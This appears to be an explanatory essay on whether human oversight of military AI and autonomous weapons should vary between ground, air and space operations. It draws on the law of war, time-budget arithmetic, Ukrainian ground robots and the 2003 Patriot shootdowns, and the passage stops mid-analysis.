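# Whether human oversight of military AI should differ between ground, air and space operations

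## What human oversight is and what an operational domain is

Human oversight of military AI means that people direct, watch, approve, stop and answer for what a military AI system does, before, during and after its use. Armed forces use such systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Some are autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Others are decision-support systems, which find or rank targets and leave the decision to a person. The three settings differ in how long a person has to think, whether a link to the machine exists, and who gets hurt when the machine is wrong. The question is whether those differences justify different degrees of oversight, or whether something else, such as the kind of target, should determine how much oversight is needed.

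The camera on an armed robot guarding a fence might detect someone walking towards it in the dark who could be an infiltrator or a farmer. Holding fire for another ten seconds usually does little harm, since nobody is inside the robot.

A missile-defence battery is in a different position when its radar picks up what appears to be an incoming missile. Shooting it down kills nobody aboard unless it is actually an airliner, but a ten-second delay may kill the people at the missile's target.

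When one satellite approaches another, it may be inspecting it, drifting, or about to damage it. Probably no one is nearby, the owners may be out of contact with their satellites at that moment, and misreading the approach could start a crisis between governments.

Where a system operates, how fast it must act and what it targets are separate questions. Many people's first reaction, which mixes them up, is probably that the robot should wait for a person, the battery should not have to, and the satellite falls somewhere in between.

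### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of oversight describes a loop in which a machine senses something, processes it and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the specific action. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes border sentry guns of this type, which pick out human targets by themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have an automatic mode like this for raids that would overwhelm a human crew. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene during the action.

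The image of the loop dates back to at least 1965. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a review of AI that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA that year, when engineers could sort control systems by whether they contained a human. DiNapoli, a United States Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should now drop the image.

One of his complaints is that the label depends on which process one treats as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping its distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with a fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft by "calling plays", because she gives the order but may not choose anything the aircraft do next.

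Another complaint is that the labels set no standard for what the person does. The Army's C-RAM is a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. An operator has to authorise the engagement, so by the usual definition there is a human in the loop. A former operator described the work as pressing a button within a window close to the limit of human reaction time. Some of the writers DiNapoli cites would call that person out of the loop. They have a point about the label, but that does not mean nobody controls the gun, since somebody decided where to put it, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on.

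### Before and after the action

All three labels describe the moment when the machine acts, but people exercise much of their control over a weapon earlier. Engineers test it and lawyers review it. Commanders write rules of engagement, the orders that set out when their forces may use force. They also limit what kinds of target the weapon may search for, where it may search and for how long.

The US Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. No person had any say after it was activated. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, discusses it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He rates the risk of error as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth,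 the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

LOCAAS was a small flying weapon designed to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles out and search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. Neither weapon had a human in or on the loop once it began its search; the difference between them was where they searched and what they searched for.

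Work concludes that once a person has deliberately launched a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it without further oversight. His example is a bomb that releases forty small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them individually would take forty operators. The ICRC takes close to the opposite view, calling live supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, an absolute minimum. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute over "meaningful human control". Many states and campaigners want that standard, but the United States directive on autonomous weapons does not specify where in the loop a human must be.

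Part of the gap closes if one asks how long the earlier human judgement stays valid. Limits set beforehand can replace a watching human only while conditions remain much as they were when someone set them. Very little changes on the ground in the few seconds between release and impact, but a bus can drive into the search area during an hour-long search. Work's account of LOCAAS supports this. He writes that a data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but at extra cost and with a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

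Oversight afterwards consists of investigation and accountability. Work wants commanders to investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants, whose causes may include faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training and hacking. Finding the right person to hold responsible is the hard part. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that Navy investigators blamed the crew and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the operator's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A missile-defence operator with a few seconds to act and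 a confusing screen is in the same position as the McCain's crew.

### Three senses of "domain"

An operational domain is a physical setting in which forces operate. JAPCC's *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, an article from a NATO-linked air power centre, criticised American joint doctrine for using the term without defining it. The U.S. Army's field manual on operations, *FM 3-0* (2022), now defines a domain as a physically defined part of the environment that requires its own skills and capabilities. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) recognises five domains (maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace) and treats them as spheres of military activity rather than as places. It links each domain only loosely to the environment of the same name, since air forces need airbases on land and land-based air defences have their effects in the air.

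Even the physical border between air and space is imprecise. The U.S. Army places the start of space where the atmosphere's effect on flying objects becomes negligible, while U.S. Space Command's area of responsibility begins at 100 kilometres. A long-range ballistic missile crosses that line twice. NATO still covers space in a chapter of its air doctrine, and the UK Ministry of Defence does not expect a separate publication until early 2027.

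"An air operation" can mean that the weapon is in the air, that the target is in the air, or that the harm occurs there. All three are true when one fighter shoots down another over the sea. When a ground-based battery shoots at aircraft, the target is in the air but the weapon is on the ground, and the U.S. Army counts it among its land capabilities. The harm can occur in either place. Hitting an airliner by mistake harms the people on board and anyone struck by the wreckage, while failing to stop a real attacker harms people on the ground.

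The Israeli Harpy is awkward in another way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes how it leaves a ground vehicle, circles for hours and then destroys radars it finds by their emissions.

| Weapon | Where the weapon is | Where the target is | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot at a fence | Ground | Ground | Ground |
| Ground-based battery firing at aircraft | Ground | Air | Air, and the ground below |
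| Harpy | Ground at launch, then air | Usually ground | Usually ground |
| Missile fired from the ground at a satellite | Ground | Space | Orbit, and people on Earth who relied on the satellite |

The effect of a rule such as "less oversight in the air" depends on whether the domain is defined by the location of the weapon or of the target. If the weapon's location counts, the rule loosens control over a drone that bombs a house. If the target's location counts, the drone stays under the stricter ground rule, and a ground-based missile-defence battery gets the looser one. A person could reasonably support one version of the rule and strongly object to the other.

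### What the law requires in every domain

The law of war sets a minimum that does not depend on the domain. Its main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction.** Those who fight must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may aim only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
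- **Precautions in attack.** They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit incidental harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

An "attack" here includes violence in defence, as the ICRC explains in its online casebook, so the crew of a missile-defence battery owes these duties too. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the rule of distinction is also binding as customary law, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found in 2005.

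The rules vary somewhat by domain. The protocol's rules cover land, air or sea warfare that may affect civilians on land, so their reach depends largely on where the effect falls. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions, whereas the general standard is "all feasible" precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, notes this difference. The protocol does not mention space, but lawyers usually apply its rules there through the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds its parties to follow international law in space.

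None of this determines where in the loop a person must be. Work holds that only people can make the legal judgements, and that responsibility for them can never pass to a machine. Some military lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis, which software might one day do as well as people. But the duty of precaution does bear on timing. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), stressed that the duty continues up to the attack and sometimes through it, and that it falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, the people who design, approve and launch it must fulfil the whole duty in advance.

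### What an overseer needs

Anyone who is supposed to approve or stop a machine's action needs enough time, enough information about the situation, and a working link to the machine, such as a radio channel or a physical switch. The ICRC lists the same conditions for a human on the loop. Where signals take too long, as in deep space or far under the sea, civilian engineers already let machines act alone and supervise them from a distance.

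An overseer's need for information is easy to underrate. For example, a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing can crash it. Even a fully informed overseer may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The overseer's judgment may also vary with vividness, meaning how concretely and emotionally the harm comes across.

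For defence against something that is approaching, simple arithmetic gives the time:

$$T_{\text{budget}} = \frac{R_{\text{detect}} - R_{\text{min}}}{v_{\text{close}}}$$

$T_{\text{budget}}$ is the time budget, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can work. $R_{\text{detect}}$ is the distance at which the sensors first pick up the threat. $R_{\text{min}}$ is the minimum intercept range, the shortest distance at which hitting the threat still does any good. $v_{\text{close}}$ is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. A person can approve the shot only if

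$$T_{\text{budget}} > t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{engage}}$$

Sensing time is how long the system takes to turn a first detection into a track that somebody can identify. Transmission time is how long the data takes to reach the person and the order takes to come back. Decision time is how long the person takes to look, understand and choose. Engagement time runs from the order until the interceptor reaches the threat.

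The formula assumes a steady closing speed, which real missiles do not always keep, but it shows why time to decide is short. Doubling the closing speed halves the total time available, but the machine's own delays do not shrink to match, and the person has only the time that remains after them. Better radar and faster interceptors therefore give the person more time to think, while consulting a distant headquarters leaves less.

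Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient, since a C-RAM operator can pass it by pressing a button in time. Moving the person from in the loop to on the loop does not solve the problem, because a supervisor still has to notice the mistake, decide and send the stop command before the weapon fires. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

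The inequality also applies only when something is approaching. A robot watching a fence or a drone over a parked truck faces no closing speed. The pressure to act quickly comes from the worry that the target will leave or shoot first, and a commander can often accept that risk and wait. Saxon wants designers to slow autonomous weapons to a pace at which people can still reason and apply the law. That is possible for the robot and the drone, but not for a missile-defence battery, because the enemy chose the missile's speed.

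## Ground operations: people as targets and civilians nearby

People who want close oversight of military AI usually want it most in ground operations, where the target is often a person and a camera may not show what makes that person a lawful target. A farmer digging beside a road and a fighter burying a mine there can look the same from 300 metres away.

Additional Protocol I protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A person's status can therefore depend on their conduct and intent, and it can change quickly. Lawyers still disagree about how soon a civilian who stops fighting regains protection. The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one.

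The protocol also forbids attacks on prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do not resume fighting or try to escape. Software could probably learn to recognise two raised hands, but it would have more trouble with a man who raises only one because his other arm is broken, or with someone lying still in a ditch who could be dying or aiming a weapon.

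Soldiers already surrender to robots. Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* describes a video from January 2026 that appears to show three Russians leaving a building with their arms raised in front of a machine-gun robot. One seems to be covered in blood, and an aerial drone also seems to be monitoring them. Ukraine also says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation in which it dropped remote-controlled ground robots behind Russian lines, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg*. The surrender in the video was about as easy to recognise as a surrender can be, so it is weak evidence that a robot without an operator could handle harder cases.

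Terrain makes identification even harder. A ground robot's camera sits so close to the ground that a low wall can hide a person completely. The operator usually needs an aerial drone to see what the camera misses. Hills, ruins and undergrowth also block radio signals. An operator on the ground may therefore have plenty of time but lack information or a working link.

### Armed robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The vast majority were supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a ground-robot battalion, combat makes up only 2 percent of the robots' tasks, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The mission totals are therefore a poor guide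 to the use of lethal force, since supply robots need drivers but don't require anyone to approve a shot.

Russia also uses ground robots, though the figures are less reliable. Ukraine claims to have hit over 4,000 of them in 2026 alone, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213.

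The best-described combat case is a Droid TW 12.7, a machine-gun robot made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, which defended an intersection for 45 days with its operator about 10 kilometres away. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that aerial drones watched the area and relayed what they saw in real time. Once a threat was confirmed, the operator received a signal and fired the machine gun. This kept a human in the loop and, usefully, the operator did not depend on the robot's own camera. The account comes from the corps that ran the operation, which had an incentive to present it favourably.

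Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported the operation, told the same outlet that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live where the army fights. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that small attack drones did so in a test around mid-2024.

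The robots may be capable of more autonomy than their operators use. DevDroid's software detects people at up to 1,000 metres by day and at 600 to 700 metres with a thermal camera. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes one mode that alerts the operator to anything that moves and another that looks specifically for people. Detecting a person does not establish who the person is, and in this description the operator does the remaining work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Machine Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault and Wins* credits a sister model with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". That claim concerns the robot's capabilities, but the reported combat uses involve remote operators.

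The radio link is one of two pressures that could change this. Designers built many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but War on the Rocks reports that supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that enemy drones watch. At the robots' typical speed, one trip can require hours of uninterrupted control. Russia has also begun jamming the satellite frequencies that many of the robots use.

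So far, units seem to have responded mainly by automating the driving. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that a National Guard regiment scanned a route with a laser and then sent a robot along nearly 20 kilometres of it without operator input. Driving this way doesn't require the robot to fire by itself. A robot that loses its link can keep driving with its gun locked, and at worst the army would lose the robot and its cargo.

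The other pressure is a shortage of people. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. But Ukrainian officers say that ground robots are harder to operate than aerial drones and take a lot of training. Russian sources claim that 28 armed robots attacked near Lyman in late October, though Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* found no Ukrainian confirmation as of 6 November. If attacks of that size become common, commanders will want one operator to run several robots. An operator approving shots for five machines can give each only a fraction of the attention that the intersection robot got.

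### Sentry guns and target recognition for tanks

A border sentry gun is about the easiest case for using autonomous weapons against people. It stays in one place, a cable can connect it to its operator, and fences and signs keep most civilians out of its field of fire. Even so, a person usually authorises each shot. The South Korean company DoDAAM built its Super aEgis II turret with an automatic firing mode, then added safeguards at its customers' request.

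The customers were probably right. With a fence, the operator can tell that someone is where they should not be, but not who they are. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier defected by running across the border at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him, and South Korean soldiers dragged him to safety. A gun set to fire at anyone in uniform coming south would have killed him.

Aided target recognition is software that searches the view from a vehicle's sights, marks likely targets and leaves the firing to the crew. The U.S. Army's ATLAS project, announced in 2019, aimed to let tank crews find and engage targets at least three times faster than they could by hand. After news reports about AI-powered killing machines, the Army added a statement that its policy on autonomous weapons still applied.

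Vehicles are easier to recognise than fighters. An enemy tank has a distinctive shape and heat signature, and it is a military object even when parked. A program may still mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one, or miss a crew climbing out to surrender. The gunner is there to catch those mistakes, but the speed that makes the software attractive leaves less time to catch them. The software improves safety only if the gunner uses the seconds it saves to check the target again, and automation bias makes the gunner more likely to fire sooner instead.

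### Active protection, where nobody can approve the shot

An active protection system defends a vehicle against rockets and missiles. Radar or other sensors detect the incoming projectile, a computer works out whether it will hit the vehicle, and the system fires something to destroy or deflect it.

A shoulder-fired rocket may fly at around 300 metres per second. If somebody fires it from 100 metres away, the time budget cannot exceed

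$$\frac{100\ \text{m}}{300\ \text{m/s}} \approx 0.33\ \text{s}$$

and the minimum intercept range makes the real figure smaller. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to an expected flash of light. That leaves no time to work out what the flash means, so requiring approval for each shot would in practice mean switching the system off.

Manuela Tudosia, writing in European Security & Defence, reports that such systems "are generally accepted" and sit outside the controversy over lethal autonomous weapons. The target explains this better than speed does, since a machine gun that shot at people within a third of a second would be very controversial. A rocket in flight has no civilian status to check and cannot surrender, and destroying it kills nobody aboard. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous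 ones, which decide under uncertainty. Whether an object is approaching at rocket speed on a path that ends at the vehicle is close to unambiguous, while whether a man in a doorway is hostile is much less clear.

The remaining danger is that the interception can throw fragments at infantry or civilians beside the vehicle. People have to decide in advance where to switch the system on and how far away friendly soldiers should walk. Connecting the same sensors to a gun that shot back at whoever fired the rocket would create another danger, because the rocket's path might lead back to a window that could have a family behind it. Breaking Defense reported a related distinction in United States policy, which exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, but not those that target people.

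Ground-based active protection systems operate with less human control over each shot than almost any other system in this section. A rule requiring a human in the loop for all ground weapons would forbid them, and would probably get tank crews killed without protecting any civilians.

### How much of the hurry is a choice

When a car approaches a checkpoint too fast, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, because if the car contains a bomb he will die. If a robot is at the checkpoint and its operator is in a bunker, most of the reason to shoot so quickly disappears, since the car might only destroy a machine that costs between $10,000 and $30,000. Oleg Fedorishin, DevDroid's head of research, made the same point about surrender. In remarks relayed by Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, he said that if a Russian who seems to be giving up sets off a grenade instead,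 the worst outcome is some destroyed metal.

Ukrainian commanders already accept losing robots to save their own soldiers. War on the Rocks describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him back alive. An army willing to lose six robots to save one soldier could also accept losing one occasionally to avoid shooting a civilian, by ordering operators to hold fire until they know what they are looking at.

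This has limits, because a robot may have people to protect even though nobody is inside it. It may be escorting infantry, or guarding an intersection where an enemy breakthrough would reach the soldiers behind it. Fedorishin suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were probably close to the robots that took prisoners, which would mean that they were at risk too. An enemy who learns that robots hesitate may also exploit this, for instance by faking surrender to get close.

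Ukrainian units earn points for each successful robot mission and exchange them for equipment. This could encourage an operator to shoot early rather than risk losing the robot while waiting, unless commanders also give credit for holding fire. No published account shows that this has happened, but it is worth checking.

The time pressure on a robot's operator comes partly from the enemy and partly from how much the commander decides the robot, the position and the mission are worth.

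### The Ranger platoon

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point in October, is the strongest recent plea for human judgement on the ground. Ramos describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. They had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

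Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit fellow Rangers. A gunshot wounded one, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

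He thinks a person should still have made the decision, though AI could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but he rules them out for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers read such a scene through context and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns. He does not think more data will fix this, because in his view AI only computes and does not exercise judgment.

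His own story supports this less than he seems to think. Everything he says a human leader needs was present, including experienced soldiers, good optics and radio contact, yet two Rangers were still wounded. The case shows that human judgement can fail even when conditions are as good as they get twenty hours into a firefight, but it does not show that software would have failed more often. Even if computing is not judging, a system that lacks understanding may still make fewer mistakes on a particular task. People also have to infer intent from posture, movement and place, and they can get it wrong.

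The story supports a narrower conclusion much better. Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent. Once everyone has heard that the enemy is closing in, any movement on the ridge looks like the enemy, so the second and third reports might have added less than they seemed to. A fourth observer would probably have agreed too. Ramos needed a different kind of information, such as the positions of the other platoons, and a system that compared those with the line of fire might have stopped the shot. This is a good argument for software that can object to a human decision, but a weaker one for a human who can object to software, unless that human knows something the software does not.

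Ramos is most persuasive on accountability. Within moments of the shooting, one identifiable person said he had made the decision. If an autonomous weapon had fired, an investigator would have had to trace the decision through the people who designed, tested, configured and launched it.

### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes nearly the opposite position in an article also written for the Modern War Institute. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, with little other information. Soldiers then see a white van, which might be carrying explosives or furniture.

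Defenders of human control say that the soldiers can use context: how the van moves, what time it is, whether it is near a known threat, and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro replies that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. Another objection is that every combat situation is new. Santoro answers that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, he sees little reason to expect one exhausted person to do better.

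He also argues that somebody has to choose how to balance two kinds of error, missing a real threat and attacking a harmless van, because reducing one generally increases the other. He wants the military to set that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with whoever is on duty. People would design and calibrate the system and monitor it for signs of general failure, but overriding individual decisions would not be the main safeguard.

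Simple arithmetic supports his doubts about human identification. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 passing white vans carry attackers, and that an observer classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. The observer flags 9 of the 10 hostile vans and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged vans, or one in twelve, are dangerous. When real threats are rare, even a good observer's alarms are mostly false, whether the observer is a person or a program.

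The choice between errors also has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probability that the van is hostile, $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the harm done by attacking a harmless van, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm done by sparing a hostile one. If these harms were all that mattered, attacking would make sense only if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If sparing a hostile van does only a ninth as much harm as attacking a harmless one, the threshold rises to 90 percent. The law of war does not reduce to this formula, and a 51 percent chance of being right would not satisfy the duty to verify a target. But the formula shows why a robot without a crew should need stronger evidence before it fires than a soldier would, since taking the soldiers away from the checkpoint lowers $C_{\text{miss}}$. The robot can often get that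 evidence by waiting.

Santoro's argument is weakest here. It concerns an operator under "extreme time pressure" who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The operator of an active protection system meets both conditions, and Santoro is right about that case. The operator of the robot at the Ukrainian intersection met neither, since aerial drones supplied a second view and a robot can tolerate some delay. People can also radio another unit, fire a warning shot, or let the van go past and follow it, instead of only sorting vans into two groups. An engineer could program some of these options, but only after someone had thought of them.

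The first half of his dilemma also overlooks two problems. To learn which cues matter, a model needs examples with known answers, and armies often never find out whether a van they attacked was harmless. Enemies also adapt. If the model flags white vans that stop near checkpoints, they will use a blue one and keep moving. Human intuition suffers from both problems, but a soldier who hears about the blue van can start looking for it right away.

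Santoro does not mention that monitoring for general failure reveals a pattern of wrong attacks only after several have happened. Ramos's mistake affected one ridge, but the same error in software could recur at every checkpoint that uses the software until somebody notices. That risk is tolerable when the system shoots at rockets but very hard to defend when it shoots at vans.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a response to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, concedes that people are flawed but argues that the law of war was designed around human capacities and limits. Showing that soldiers often misidentify people therefore does not show that a machine fits the rules better. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* records the opposing view that machines with even a limited ability to tell fighters from civilians might reduce harm, while commanders stay responsible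 for judging proportionality. Settling the disagreement about harm would require error rates for people and machines looking at the same scenes, which the ridge and van examples do not include.

When a robot has time to wait, commanders can require both the software and the operator to identify a person as an attacker before it fires. The robot would then fail to fire on more real attackers, which is acceptable when the likely loss is a robot but much less so when it is a platoon. Requiring both would also help only if the operator has information that the software lacks. An operator adds very little by looking at the same camera feed with a red box already drawn around the man in the doorway.

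## Air operations: missile defence, air combat and strikes on the ground

Air operations include missile defence, combat with other aircraft and strikes on the ground. People who say AI needs less supervision in the air are usually thinking of missile defence, where there is little time to decide and the target is normally a machine. But when a drone attacks a van, its operator has the same doubts about who is inside as a soldier at a checkpoint would.

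### How long a missile-defence crew has

The time-budget inequality gives very different results for different threats. The Geran-2, a propeller-driven Russian attack drone, flies at about 185 kilometres per hour (51 metres per second). A short-range ballistic missile can travel at around 2,000 metres per second. The distances and delays below are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose a radar detects the drone 20 kilometres away, because it flies low and the horizon hides it until then, and the defenders must hit it at least 2 kilometres out. For the missile, suppose they detect it at 100 kilometres and must hit it at least 15 kilometres out. The time budgets are

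$$T_{\text{drone}} = \frac{20{,}000 - 2{,}000}{51} \approx 353\ \text{s} \qquad T_{\text{missile}} = \frac{100{,}000 - 15{,}000}{2{,}000} = 42.5\ \text{s}$$

If sensing, transmission and the interceptor's flight take 30 seconds in both cases, the rest is left for a person to decide:

| Threat | Time budget | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 353 s | 323 s |
| 25 drones at once, approved one by one | 353 s | About 13 s each |
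| One ballistic missile | 42.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Two ballistic missiles at once, approved one by one | 42.5 s | About 6 s each |

An operator who needs ten seconds to look at the screen and approve a shot has just enough time to respond to a single missile. There is not enough time if the missile flies faster than 2,125 metres per second, if a second one arrives with it, or if a call to headquarters adds three seconds.

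The number of incoming targets limits the time for human review as much as their speed does. A crew facing one drone has time to phone the nearest airport, but a crew facing 25 has about as little time for each as it would for a ballistic missile. The crew can approve firing on the whole group at once, which works well if everything in it is a drone. But the software decides what belongs to the group, so the approval is sound only if the software has sorted the targets correctly.

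### The two Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks a mostly automatic defence suited Safeguard's mission. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify.

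When the US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews turned it on in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in eleven engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

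The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The crew sent the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

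The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met the criteria. The British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, nobody fired an anti-radiation missile at coalition ground systems during the war.

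The Tornado did not answer because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to radio their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

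The board listed these failures among its contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the Tornado's route and the crew's training. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American inquiry put more weight on the faulty transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), it found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and had not been negligent.

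A minute is much longer than the operator in the ballistic-missile example gets, so the crew had time to hold fire. They also had the authority, but little information apart from the computer's own classification. They appeared to be the target, so they could reasonably fear that waiting would get them killed. Narrowing the criteria before the war, when no missile seemed to be coming, would have been far safer.

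After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again. Hawley writes that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the error to electromagnetic interference between radars. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and homed in on an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

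Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on some points. It said that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the command centre had ordered two missiles launched. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". If interference had created the false track, however, a second radar could have repeated the error without confirming that a missile was there. Ramos's Rangers may have made a similar mistake when several observers agreed about movement on the ridge.

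In both versions, people reviewed the threat before the missiles were launched. In Hawley's version, the safeguard itself caused the launch, because commanders were using a readiness switch to give approval, which it was not designed for. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. This supports a claim in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, that design largely determines the conditions for meaningful oversight before a system reaches its users.

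The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command announced no disciplinary action, while Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

### Why a rare error produced so many wrong shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the thirty days of the campaign, against nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Two wrongly destroyed aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. That sounds like a very good record, but as a share of Patriot's engagements it is

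$$\frac{2}{9 + 2} \approx 18\%$$

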